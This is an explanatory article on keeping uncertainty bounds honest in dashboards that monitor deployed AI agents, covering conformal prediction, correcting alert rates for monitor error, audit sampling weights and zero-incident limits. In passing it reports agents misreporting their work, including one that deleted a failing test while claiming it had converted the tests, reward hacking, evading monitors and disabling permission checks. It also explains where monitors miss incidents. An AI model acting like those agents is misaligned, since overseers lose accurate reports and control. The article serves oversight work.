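# Keeping uncertainty bounds honest over time in AI monitoring

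## What an uncertainty bound on a monitored AI system promises

Companies that deploy AI systems use a monitor, which is a program or another AI model, to score or flag what those systems do. A dashboard summarizes the results in a few figures, such as the share of sessions that went wrong last week, a risk score, and a forecast for tomorrow. A good dashboard also shows an uncertainty bound, which is a range around each figure with a stated level, such as 90%. Staff revise the bound as evidence comes in. After some months, the system may have changed and the bound may have narrowed many times, and it is no longer obvious what the 90% refers to or whether it is still true.

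### Monitors, dashboards and the people who act on them

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a very simple runtime monitor. A verifier model scores a language model's output as it is generated, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a fixed threshold. The alarm can halt the output, pass it to a stronger verifier or call in a human reviewer. False alarms interrupt harmless work, and missed detections give a false sense of security. The score is only a proxy for whether the output is actually safe. Ideally a group of experts would judge every output, but in practice labelled outcomes (cases whose true status a reviewer or a later event has established) are scarce.

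Other monitors check the records afterwards. OpenAI ran one for five months over tens of millions of trajectories, the step-by-step records of what its internal coding agents did. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that no real conversation triggered the highest severity level and that about 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate one, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. The moderate cases went to the company's safety oversight and security incident teams. At Anthropic, about 50 trajectories a week reach human reviewers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog rud.is's commentary on the company's second risk report.

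Reviewers act on single alerts, while managers use rates and trends to make larger decisions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes pausing its higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. Outsiders also use rates and trends. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) is part of a public record of AI incidents. It argues for keeping such a record because incident reports in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power helped industry and regulators spot recurring risks.

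Some of the ratings people act on have no bound that anyone could check. Anthropic's August report raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although, as rud.is notes, the company acknowledged that its arguments probably still supported "very low". A rating in words can change out of precaution alone, and it is hard to say what later event would show it was wrong. A bound with a stated confidence level is easier to check, because one can count how often the true value fell inside it.

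Few people seem to do the counting. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops on monitoring, with over 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, reports the results. It defines monitoring as any measurement once a system is at least partly in operation, and sorts it into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the infrastructure holds up, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects on society. It found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary but little agreement on how to do it. One participant called the recording of uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Others lacked reliable labels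 to check against, or could not tell when a model had become outdated. They asked how often to monitor, who can act on a finding, and how the statistics must change when a pre-release test becomes ongoing measurement.

This evidence is qualitative. It comes from papers that appeared before the summer of 2025 and anonymous remarks in workshop notes, so we cannot use it to estimate what fraction of dashboards lack a bound. But the statistical question has a fairly definite answer, and most of the difficulty is in specifying what a bound is supposed to guarantee.

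### A coding agent with a known incident rate

The following example is invented so that the true incident rate is known. Suppose a company runs a coding agent, and each day reviewers draw 200 of its sessions at random and label each one as an incident or not. The true incident rate is 1% on days 1 to 60. After a model update, it is 4% on days 61 to 90, and then it returns to 1%. The update is a regime shift, a lasting change in the process that generates outcomes. On days 120 to 122, the sample also contains 20 incidents a day from a single customer's script. Such a short run of incidents that share a cause is a burst.

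The company's dashboard shows two things: the incident rate with a bound around it, and a 90% band for the number of incidents among the next day's 200 sessions. On a calm day, with the rate at 1%, the binomial formula gives these chances:

| Incidents among 200 sessions | Chance | Chance of this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 85.8% |
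| 4 | 9.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 or more | 5.2% | 100% |

Coverage is the share of occasions when the true value lies inside the bound, and a miss is an occasion when it lies outside. The target level is the coverage stated on the dashboard. Statisticians write it as 1 − α, so a 90% band has α = 0.1. The band "0 to 4" covers 94.8% of calm days, which is more than the company asked for. But "0 to 3" covers only 85.8%, and there is no band between the two because the counts are whole numbers.

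Coverage is easy to achieve with a wide band. The band "0 to 200" always contains the true value, but nobody learns anything from it. The bound's width therefore matters as much as its coverage, and a good method reaches the target coverage with a band narrow enough to use.

### A rate and a forecast need different bounds

During the calm period, the true rate is a fixed number that the company does not know. With n labelled sessions, the usual 90% bound on a rate p extends about 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side of the estimate. For a rate of 1%, this is 0.37 percentage points after ten days (2,000 sessions) and 0.15 points after sixty (12,000 sessions). If conditions never changed, the width would go to zero as data accumulated, as it should when the rate being estimated is fixed.

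Tomorrow's count is another matter. Even an engineer who knew for certain that the rate was 1% would see 0 incidents on some days and 4 on others. The variance of the forecast error has two parts:

200 p(1 − p) + 200² p(1 − p)/n

The left-hand term is the natural spread of the outcomes, and the right-hand term comes from not knowing p. At a rate of 1%, the natural spread contributes 1.98 however much data the company has. Not knowing the rate contributes another 1.98 after one day but only 0.03 after sixty. The typical error (the square root of the sum) therefore falls from 2.0 incidents to 1.42, and more data can't bring it below 1.41. A forecast band should settle at the width set by this natural spread.

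A rule that keeps shrinking a forecast band is therefore wrong by construction. Suppose the dashboard converted its rate bound into a forecast. After sixty days the bound runs from about 0.85% to 1.15%, which is 1.7 to 2.3 incidents in 200 sessions. The only whole number in that range is 2, and exactly 2 incidents occur on 27% of calm days, yet the range would still be displayed as a 90% band. More data would make it even narrower. The mistake is easy to make because the rate bound and the forecast band appear on the same screen and come from the same labels.

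Even the rate bound should shrink as data accumulates only if conditions stay the same. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, argue that a deployed system's risk changes with its data, hardware, model and surroundings, so developers cannot settle it before release. If they are right, an incident rate has to refer to a particular time. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) defines the risk at any moment as the average loss over the most recent N cases. Under this definition, old data stops helping once it leaves the window. In the coding example, a ten-day window would keep the rate bound at about 0.37 points either way, however long the deployment ran.

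### Split conformal prediction

The company in the example could compute "0 to 4" from the binomial formula only because its true rate is part of the story. Real dashboards need a way to set a band without knowing the distribution. The standard one is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s. In the variant called split conformal prediction, as Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, set it out, the steps are these:

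1. Choose a score that measures how badly an outcome fits the forecast. A common choice is the distance between the two. For incident counts the count itself will do, since only high counts worry anyone.
2. Take a calibration set, meaning past labelled outcomes that played no part in fitting the forecasting model, and compute the score of each. Here these are the sixty daily counts from days 1 to 60.
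3. Sort the scores and find the value that about 90% of them do not exceed. This is the quantile.
4. Publish as the band every outcome whose score is no higher than that value.

The proof uses ranks. It assumes that the update never happened and that day 61 was another calm day. We rank that day's count with the other sixty from lowest to highest, breaking ties at random. If the 61 days are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, the new day is equally likely to have any of the 61 ranks. The chance that it ranks among the lowest 55 is 55/61, or 90.2%. The 55th smallest of the sixty old counts can therefore serve as the upper end of the band, because the new count has at least a 90.2% chance of not exceeding it.

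The band uses the 55th score because the 54th, although exactly 90% of sixty, covers only 54/61, or 88.5%, once the new day is counted. In general, the band uses the score at place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the size of the calibration set and 1 − α is the target coverage. Schirmer and colleagues make an equivalent correction when they set their alarm threshold, in effect counting the unseen case as one more error. With fewer than nine calibration days, no score ranks high enough for a 90% target, and the band has to be unlimited.

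The rank argument does not depend on the agent, the monitor or the shape of the distribution, which is why the method has spread so widely. But the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new days. In the coding example, the 55th smallest count is 4 in about 78% of possible sixty-day histories, 3 in about 13%, and 5 or more in the remaining 9%. A company whose 55th smallest count was 3 would publish "0 to 3", and that band would cover 85.8% of calm days for as long as the company kept it. Schirmer and colleagues offer a stricter alternative that controls the error for all but a small chosen fraction of calibration sets. It requires a more cautious threshold and, typically, a larger calibration set.

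The exchangeability assumption is the more serious weakness. It holds for independent draws from an unchanging process, but not for sixty days under the old model and one day under the new one. After the update, the band "0 to 4" covers fewer than one day in ten. Bursts also break the assumption. Days 120 to 122 are bad together because they share a cause, so shuffling the days would destroy information contained in their order.

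### Four guarantees and the decisions they serve

"90%" can mean at least four things on a dashboard.

| Guarantee | Meaning at a 90% target | Decision it suits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | On one day chosen in advance, the bound holds with 90% probability | A review with a set date | Exchangeable data |
| Anytime-valid | With 90% probability, the bound holds on every day at once | Pausing or rolling back as soon as the figures look bad | Random sampling, and a steady rate or a target that moves with it |
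| Long-run | Averaged over the whole deployment, the bound holds on 90% of days | Staffing, and audits of the dashboard itself | No assumption about the data, given a suitable rule |
| Local | Within a recent stretch or one group of cases, the bound holds about 90% of the time | Relying on today's band, or on one customer's | Some assumption about how conditions change |

A release review on day 60 needs only the fixed-time guarantee. But a dashboard makes it easy for people to check every morning and act on the worst result they see. Suppose it computes a new bound on the rate from each day's 200 sessions, and each bound holds with exactly 90% probability. Over sixty days, six bounds will be wrong on average, and the chance that all sixty hold is 0.9⁶⁰, or less than 0.2%. Someone who waits for the first surprising bound before acting will almost certainly be responding to a chance error.

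*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) argues for the anytime-valid guarantee in contractual terms. The client has one deployment and one stream of cases, and the risk limit applies throughout, so a guarantee that holds only on average across hypothetical deployments is of little use. Whether the client needs an upper or a lower bound on risk then depends on whether the system must be shown to be safe or shown to be harmful. The method in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* requires evidence of safety. It computes an anytime-valid upper bound on recent risk from a small number of labels, and the system switches to a safe fallback when that bound signals a possible breach of the limit. Banerjee and Raju describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that requires evidence of harm. It combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones to compute an anytime-valid lower bound on risk, and raises an alarm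 only once harm has demonstrably risen. A company will prefer the upper bound if it worries more about undetected harm than about needless shutdowns, and the lower bound if the reverse is true.

Anytime validity suits a rate bound but not a forecast band. A fixed rate can stay inside a shrinking bound forever, but daily counts keep varying. Even a good band such as "0 to 4" has only about a 4% chance of containing every daily count over sixty calm days. A band that almost never missed would be far too wide to be useful, so the choice for forecasts is between the long-run and the local guarantee.

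The long-run guarantee has the advantage that it can be met on any sequence of outcomes, without assuming exchangeability or a model of change. Gibbs and Candès proved this for adaptive conformal inference, a rule that widens the band after each miss and narrows it after each hit. The guarantee is useful to a manager who wants to know how often the reviewers' workload will overflow in a year.

Long-run coverage is of little or no use to someone reading today's band, who wants local coverage. In their tests, Gibbs and Candès measure local coverage as the share of days on which the band contained the true value, over a window of 500 trading days centered on the day in question. A live dashboard can use only the days before it. The strictest form of local coverage is a 90% probability that tomorrow's band will contain the true value, given everything seen so far. This can't be guaranteed without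 assumptions, because if tomorrow may differ from every earlier day in any way at all, no fixed band narrower than the full range of 0 to 200 is safe. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) assume that cases are independent of one another, though their distribution may jump or drift. Under that assumption, they can bound how far coverage strays from the target on individual days.

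### A band that is right 90% of the time and useless

Long-run coverage, even when guaranteed without assumptions, is not enough without local coverage, because a rule can achieve it while ignoring the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. The rule outputs the widest possible set at 90% of time steps and the narrowest possible set at the other 10%. The wide sets always contain the true value and the narrow ones never do, so coverage over T steps is within 1/T of the 90% target. Spreading the narrow sets evenly through the deployment keeps the running average close to 90% throughout.

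For the coding agent, this means publishing "0 to 200" on nine days out of ten and an empty band on the tenth. The narrowest set has to be empty here because a band containing only the number 2 would be right on some days by luck. An auditor who checked only long-run coverage would pass this dashboard, even through the model update and the burst, although its band is never useful to the engineer on duty. Liang and colleagues prove a version of the same point with sets that are always either empty or unlimited but achieve exactly the target long-run coverage.

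Both groups propose a measure that catches the trick, but they propose different ones. Bhatnagar and colleagues penalize each band for being too narrow or too wide. At a 90% target, the penalty per unit is nine times as large when the band is too narrow. The regret is the total penalty minus that of the best single width in hindsight. Let D be the largest possible distance between forecast and outcome, and suppose the true distance is always D/2. A constant band of that size would incur no penalty. Over 100 steps, the data-free rule incurs a penalty of 0.05D on each of the ninety wide steps and 0.45D on each of the ten narrow ones, so its regret is 9D, and this grows in proportion to time. They also ask for low regret on every stretch of the deployment, because a rule can look fine overall and fail after a change. If the right width is 1 for the first half and 100 for the second, the best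 single width for the whole period is a poor standard for either half.

Liang and colleagues object that penalties of this kind have no direct link to the coverage the user was promised. They prefer to measure the distance between actual and target coverage at each step and add up the distances. Coverage is 100% on the days with "0 to 200", which is 10 points too high, and zero on the empty days, which is 90 points too low. These errors cancel in the long-run average, but the average distance from the target is 18 points.

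Their measure is more natural for a dashboard because it uses the same units as the promise, but their guarantees depend on an independence assumption. On days 1 to 119 of the example, that assumption is harmless because the reviewers draw sessions at random and the update changes the rate without tying one incident to another. On days 120 to 122, the assumption is false because twenty incidents a day come from the same script. The interval-by-interval penalty of Bhatnagar and colleagues still applies on those three days because it doesn't assume independence, but the engineer could not infer from a low penalty how likely the next band is to hold.

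## Turning alerts into labelled outcomes and a rate

All the guarantees described so far depend on comparing a bound with what happened. The company needs labelled outcomes to count hits and misses, fill a calibration set or estimate a rate, but a monitor supplies only alerts. An alert is a guess that a reviewer would call the session an incident. Some of these guesses are wrong, and the monitor also misses some real incidents. A band built from alerts may therefore have perfect coverage for tomorrow's number of alerts and still be badly wrong about the number of incidents.

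### How often alerts are wrong

In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) checked 510 alarms against the true labels, across four combinations of benchmark dataset and safety monitor. Depending on the combination, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms came from safe trajectories. They attribute this to deliberate caution by designers, who set permissive thresholds and flag borderline cases because they fear missing something unsafe. A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because false and genuine alarms were mixed together throughout the score ranking.

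The share of alarms that are false is probably higher on live traffic than on a benchmark, because incidents are rarer. Suppose the coding agent runs 10,000 sessions a day, of which 1% are incidents, and the monitor flags 80% of the incidents and 4.24% of the harmless sessions. It then raises 80 genuine alarms and 420 false ones, so 84% of its alarms are false. If the company tested the monitor on a benchmark in which half the sessions were incidents, and it flagged the same percentages of incidents and harmless sessions, only 5% of its alarms would be false. A false-alarm share measured on a benchmark therefore applies to a deployment only if the two have similar incident rates.

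A monitor that catches nearly all misbehavior can still raise many false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary, reports that AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking (cheating on how a task is scored) in agent logs. Reviewers would face 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

Someone therefore has to review the sessions carefully. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce. In one, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it failed to convert. To label that session, a reviewer has to compare the agent's summary with its actions, and needs a definition of "incident" that makes clear whether such a summary counts.

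Labelling alerts is expensive when the records are long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a hack by a swarm of agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and METR's team spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read them. Labels produced by an AI have their own error rates, so the correction below applies to them as well.

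### Correcting a flagged rate for monitor errors

The monitor's detection rate is the share of real incidents that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Together they determine how many sessions it flags overall:

flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

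Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

In the coding example, the monitor flags 5% of sessions. Suppose the company's tests put the detection rate at 80% and the false positive rate at 4.5%. The formula then gives an incident rate of 0.5/75.5, or 0.66%. The numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small error in the false positive rate changes the result a lot. A false positive rate of 5% would give zero, and 4% would give 1.3%. The monitor's real false positive rate is 4.24%, which makes the true incident rate 1%. An error of about a quarter of a percentage point in one input has therefore made the estimate a third too low.

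The detection rate affects the estimate much less than the false positive rate does. Raising it from 60% to 90% only lowers the estimate from 0.90% to 0.58%. Near these values, a one-percentage-point error in the false positive rate shifts the estimate by about 1.3 points, while the same error in the detection rate shifts it by less than 0.01. When incidents are rare, nearly all sessions are harmless, so even a slight change in how often the monitor flags them outweighs the alerts from real incidents.

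More traffic doesn't help. The usual 90% bound, which accounts only for chance variation in the number of flags, has these widths:

| Sessions monitored | Chance variation in the corrected rate | Range if the false positive rate is anywhere from 4% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ± 0.47 points | 0 to 1.3%, plus chance variation |
| 1 million | ± 0.05 points | 0 to 1.3%, plus chance variation |
| 100 million | ± 0.005 points | 0 to 1.3%, plus chance variation |

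After a million sessions, a dashboard that ignored the uncertainty in the false positive rate would show a bound of about 0.61% to 0.71%. The true rate of 1% is far outside that range, and more traffic would narrow the range around the wrong value.

More labels do help. To estimate the false positive rate to within half a percentage point at 90% confidence, the company needs about 4,650 labelled harmless sessions, or more than three weeks of work for reviewers who label 200 sessions a day. To get within a tenth of a point, it needs 25 times as many. If reviewers instead labelled 4,650 sessions drawn at random from all traffic, the company could estimate the incident rate directly by counting the incidents among them. At a true rate of 1%, this direct estimate would be accurate to about ±0.24 points, compared with about ±0.66 for the corrected rate. The correction is therefore a poor use of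 labels for a monitor that flags mostly harmless sessions.

The same arithmetic applies to published rates. Zhang found severe cases of monitor evasion and of misrepresented success, each in around 2% of the 8,600 sessions. If the sessions are independent, chance variation adds only about 0.25 points either way. But if the labelling process wrongly marked even 1% of harmless sessions as severe in each category, about half of each figure would be false positives.

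Both error rates can also change with the system. After the update in the example, the incident rate rises to 4% and the flagged rate rises from 5% to about 7.3%. The flagged rate would have risen just as much if incidents had stayed at 1% and the new model's style had raised the false positive rate to 6.5%. Counting flags can't distinguish these two cases, so after an update the company needs fresh labels from the new model's sessions.

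### Random audits and sampling weights

Reviewers audit 200 randomly chosen sessions each day. The monitor doesn't affect which sessions are chosen, so its errors can't bias the result, and the bound on the rate narrows as labels accumulate, as long as conditions stay the same. But reviewers spend most of their time on harmless sessions, and on an average calm day they find only two incidents.

Reviewers can do better by sampling flagged and unflagged sessions separately. Of the 10,000 daily sessions, the monitor flags 500, which contain 80 incidents. The other 9,500 contain 20. If reviewers label 100 sessions from each group, each flagged session they label represents 5, and each unflagged one represents 95. On average, they find 16 incidents in the flagged sample and 0.21 in the unflagged sample, which represent 80 and 20 incidents respectively. The weighted total averages 100 incidents,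 or 1% of sessions, which matches the true rate.

The estimate can jump from one day to the next. On about four days in five, reviewers find no incidents among the unflagged sessions, and the estimate is near 0.8%. On most other days they find one, and the estimate is about 1.75%. Even so, the typical error is just under 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 200 sessions drawn from all traffic. The error is smallest when about 140 of the 200 labels go to sessions that the monitor did not flag. Most incidents are in the flagged group, but the unflagged group is so large that a little uncertainty about its incident rate adds more error than a lot of uncertainty about the flagged group's rate.

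In general, each labelled case gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. The weights matter a great deal when sampling fractions differ widely, as they do in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models. According to rud.is, two monitors ran at these fractions:

| Internal traffic | Fraction monitored | One incident found stands for |
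|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking outputs from common agent software | 100% | 1 |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding-agent software | 25% | 4 |
| Extended-thinking outputs with signs of tool use | 5% | 20 |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 500 |
| Everything else | about 0.02% | about 5,000 |

If one incident turns up in fully monitored traffic and another in traffic sampled at 0.2%, the raw count is 2 but the weighted count is 501. The weights multiply across the steps that lead to a label. If the monitor on the 0.2% sample catches 80% of incidents, each one it finds stands for 625. If reviewers then look at a random half of its alerts, each confirmed incident stands for 1,250. If two monitors could each have picked up the same session, the weight is one divided by the chance that at least one of them would. With independent samples of 25% and 5%, that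 chance is 28.75% and the weight is about 3.5.

A large weight also widens the bound. If incidents occur independently, finding exactly one at a sampling fraction of 0.2% gives an estimate of 500, with a 90% bound from about 26 to about 2,370. The estimate would be right on average over many repetitions, but a manager who sees "500 incidents" without the bound would probably take it too literally.

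Sampling fractions also change. Anthropic has since expanded its offline monitoring to cover most other internal use of frontier agents, so the August fractions describe its coverage at that time. When a fraction rises, raw counts on a dashboard will jump even if the agents' behaviour hasn't changed. If a company raises a sampling fraction from 0.2% to 100%, it should expect 500 times as many raw findings from the same behaviour. The weighted rate would stay the same, with a much narrower bound.

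### When reviewers label only flagged cases

A company short of reviewers is likely to have them check only the alerts. In the coding example, they would confirm 80 incidents a day and report a rate of 0.8%, when the true rate is 1%. If the monitor's detection rate never changed, the reported rate would always be too low by the same proportion, and its trend would still be informative.

But suppose the model update on day 61 also makes incidents look different, so that the detection rate falls from 80% to 20%. There are now 400 incidents a day, but the monitor flags only 80, and reviewers confirm 80, as before. The dashboard shows a flat line through a fourfold increase. Because the confirmed count stays steady, no method for setting bounds on it will reveal a problem. A conformal band built on these counts would have excellent coverage for tomorrow's number of confirmed incidents.

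A small audit of unflagged sessions reveals the problem quickly. Auditing 100 of these sessions a day finds a missed incident about once every five days before the update, and three or four a day on average after it. The flagged cases alone cannot reveal the problem, because every labelled incident among them is one the monitor caught, so the detection rate measured on those labels would be 100%.

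The same kind of selection affects attempts to clean up the alerts. Yan and colleagues consider a company that has some sessions verified as safe and wants to find the safe ones among its alarms. The monitor let the verified sessions through but flagged the false alarms, so a classifier that learns from the verified sessions without allowing for this difference may just reproduce the monitor's mistakes. Their method adjusts for the difference and ranks alarms so that reviewers see the most likely false ones first. When reviewers can check only 5% of the alarms, it finds a third more false alarms than the best existing method tested.

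That saves effort, but it creates another selected sample. Reviewers who work from the top of such a queue see mostly false alarms, and the share of incidents they find is a poor guide to the share in the rest. To keep a usable rate, the company needs to pick some alarms for review at random and record each one's chance of being picked. A related technique, prediction-powered risk monitoring, combines a small random set of labels with monitor scores for all the traffic, and belongs with the bounds that people check every day. Late or missing labels cause similar problems for adaptive conformal inference.

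### Zero incidents and the rule of three

Monitoring reports often state that a serious kind of incident never occurred. A count of zero is informative, but the usual formula for an uncertainty bound fails on it. When the estimated rate p is zero, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is also zero, so the bound has no width.

A better approach is to ask how high the rate could be before a run of zeros became surprising. If each of N independent sessions has probability p of being an incident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

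(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pN), so pN is about −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The limit is therefore about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. For one day's audit of 200 sessions, the limit is 1.5%. So a day with no incidents is good evidence against the 4% rate that follows the update, but it's quite compatible with the calm rate of 1%, at which 13% of days have no incidents.

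In March 2026, OpenAI reported zero cases at the highest severity level across tens of millions of trajectories. If we cautiously take the number of trajectories as 10 million, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 per million, or about one in 3.3 million.

This assumes that the monitor would have caught every such case. If it catches only a share d of them, then each session produces a detected incident with probability p × d, and the limit becomes 3/(N × d):

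| Detection rate | 95% upper limit on the true rate, N = 10 million |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 per million |
| 80% | 0.4 per million |
| 10% | 3 per million |
| 1% | 30 per million |
| Unknown | No limit |

The last row follows from the formula, because the limit grows as d approaches zero, and once it passes 100% it excludes nothing. A monitor that could never recognize a certain kind of incident would report zero of them however often they happened, so the amount of traffic it checked is not by itself evidence that they are rare. The staff tests among OpenAI's moderate cases show that its monitor can catch some things, but to get a detection rate we would also need to know how many tests it missed.

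Companies can estimate the detection rate by staging incidents and counting how many the monitor catches. If it catches all of 60 staged incidents, the rule of three again gives an upper limit of 3/60, or 5%, on its miss rate, so its detection rate for incidents like those is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. The count has to cover the whole route from session to label. If an incident must get through four stages of filtering and each stage passes on 95% of real incidents, only about 81% reach a human. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that outsiders cannot assess effectiveness over that whole route from the figures companies publish.

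Staged incidents are informative only to the extent that they resemble real ones, which is a good reason to audit ordinary traffic too. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current internal traffic, among the company's checks. But an audit can't directly measure detection of very rare incidents, because at one incident per million sessions, reviewers would have to read about a million sessions to expect to find one.

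Finding no incidents is weaker evidence when the monitor checks only a sample of traffic, just as it is when the monitor misses incidents. If a monitor with perfect detection finds none in a 0.2% sample, the upper limit is 3 × 500, so as many as 1,500 incidents could have occurred in the full traffic. With a 0.02% sample, the limit is 15,000.

Anthropic reports that certain behaviours of its model Mythos 5.1, such as launching subagents with permission checks disabled, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It found no instances in the most serious categories, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and long-horizon deception. Supporting the claim that those rates are also below 0.01% would take 30,000 independent completions with perfect detection, or 300,000 with a detection rate of 10%. A large developer can easily reach these volumes, so the detection rate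 is the weaker part of the argument.

The limit also applies to the average rate over the period and across whatever systems were running. If the newest model handled only a fifth of the trajectories, its own limit is five times as high. N counts independent chances for something to go wrong, so if incidents cluster, the effective N is smaller than the number of sessions.

### Estimating rare behaviour without waiting for it

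Developers want to estimate the rate of a catastrophic behaviour without waiting for catastrophes to happen. Two recent methods get more information from each test query by estimating the probability of a bad output, whereas an ordinary test records only whether one occurred.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses "elicitation probability" for the chance that a query elicits a harmful answer. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time in a short test and still comply once in 10,000 attempts. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Much of the risk usually comes from the few worst queries, and a larger deployment will contain worse ones than any small test did.

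Their method extrapolates to those. It gives each test query with elicitation probability p a score of −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. As an invented example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (1 in 10^6), and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (1 in 10^4). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

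When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That gives a range whose top is 100 times its bottom, with 86% coverage. This is wide for a dashboard but useful for a release decision, where the alternative may be a test with no failures at all. Across all settings for this task, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The method relies on only ten scores, so it is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test. It also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, so it can't anticipate a change in what users ask.

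To use this method, one still has to measure very small probabilities for individual queries, and Jones and colleagues mostly relied on proxies, such as the probability of one specific harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any output that an automated judge calls harmful. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, sample from that version, and multiply each harmful output by a weight:

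weight = probability of the output under the real model / probability under the unsafe model

This is called importance sampling, and it uses the same principle as the audit weights. Each case from an undersampled group counts as many, so each harmful output counts as a small fraction of a case here because the unsafe model oversamples them. Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the unsafe version makes every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely, so it gives one once in ten attempts. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the real model, the developer would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.6%, sixty times the true rate.

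In practice, the weights vary a lot from output to output, so much of the effort goes into keeping the unsafe version of the model close to the original. Angell and colleagues report that they matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They also show how much ordinary testing misses. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they drew 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

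Each of these probabilities applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a developer needs estimates for many queries before drawing any conclusions about a deployment. The judge's errors can also distort an estimate. If it wrongly labelled one harmless output in 10,000 as harmful, the estimate could be 1 in 10,000 for a model that never did any harm. By the rule of three, ruling out a false positive rate that high would require people to check about 30,000 harmless outputs and find that the judge had labelled none of them harmful.

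## Narrowing bounds by rule of thumb

A company with trustworthy labels still has to decide how wide to make a bound and when to narrow it. Five simple rules are common: shrinking the bound by a fixed percentage, recomputing an ordinary interval at every look, pooling all the data, keeping only a recent window, or giving old data less weight. Any of them can be right, but each relies on an assumption that is easy to overlook. Most published tests of these rules use 95% bounds, which extend 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so the calculations for the coding agent do the same.

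### Shrinking by a fixed percentage

Suppose the dashboard narrows its bound by 5% after each week without an incident. After w such weeks, the width is 0.95ʷ times the original. The rule needs no statistical software, and it changes the bound in the right direction, because a longer record without incidents supports a narrower bound.

Its speed is wrong. The width of an interval around an estimated rate falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled sessions. If no incident has ever occurred, the upper limit falls faster, in proportion to 1/n, as the rule of three implies. Suppose the original bound came from one week of labels, and each later week adds as many:

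| Further weeks | Width under the 5% rule | Width under 1/√n | Upper limit with no incidents ever (1/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 30% | 9% |
| 52 | 7% | 14% | 1.9% |
| 104 | 0.5% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 156 | 0.03% | 8% | 0.6% |

After a year, the 5% rule has cut the width to 7% of the original. Under 1/√n, the width would be 14%, and reaching 7% would take about four years of data. For a category with no incidents, the rule's upper limit is higher than the data require for about the first 88 weeks. After that it is too low, and by three years it is about 19 times too low.

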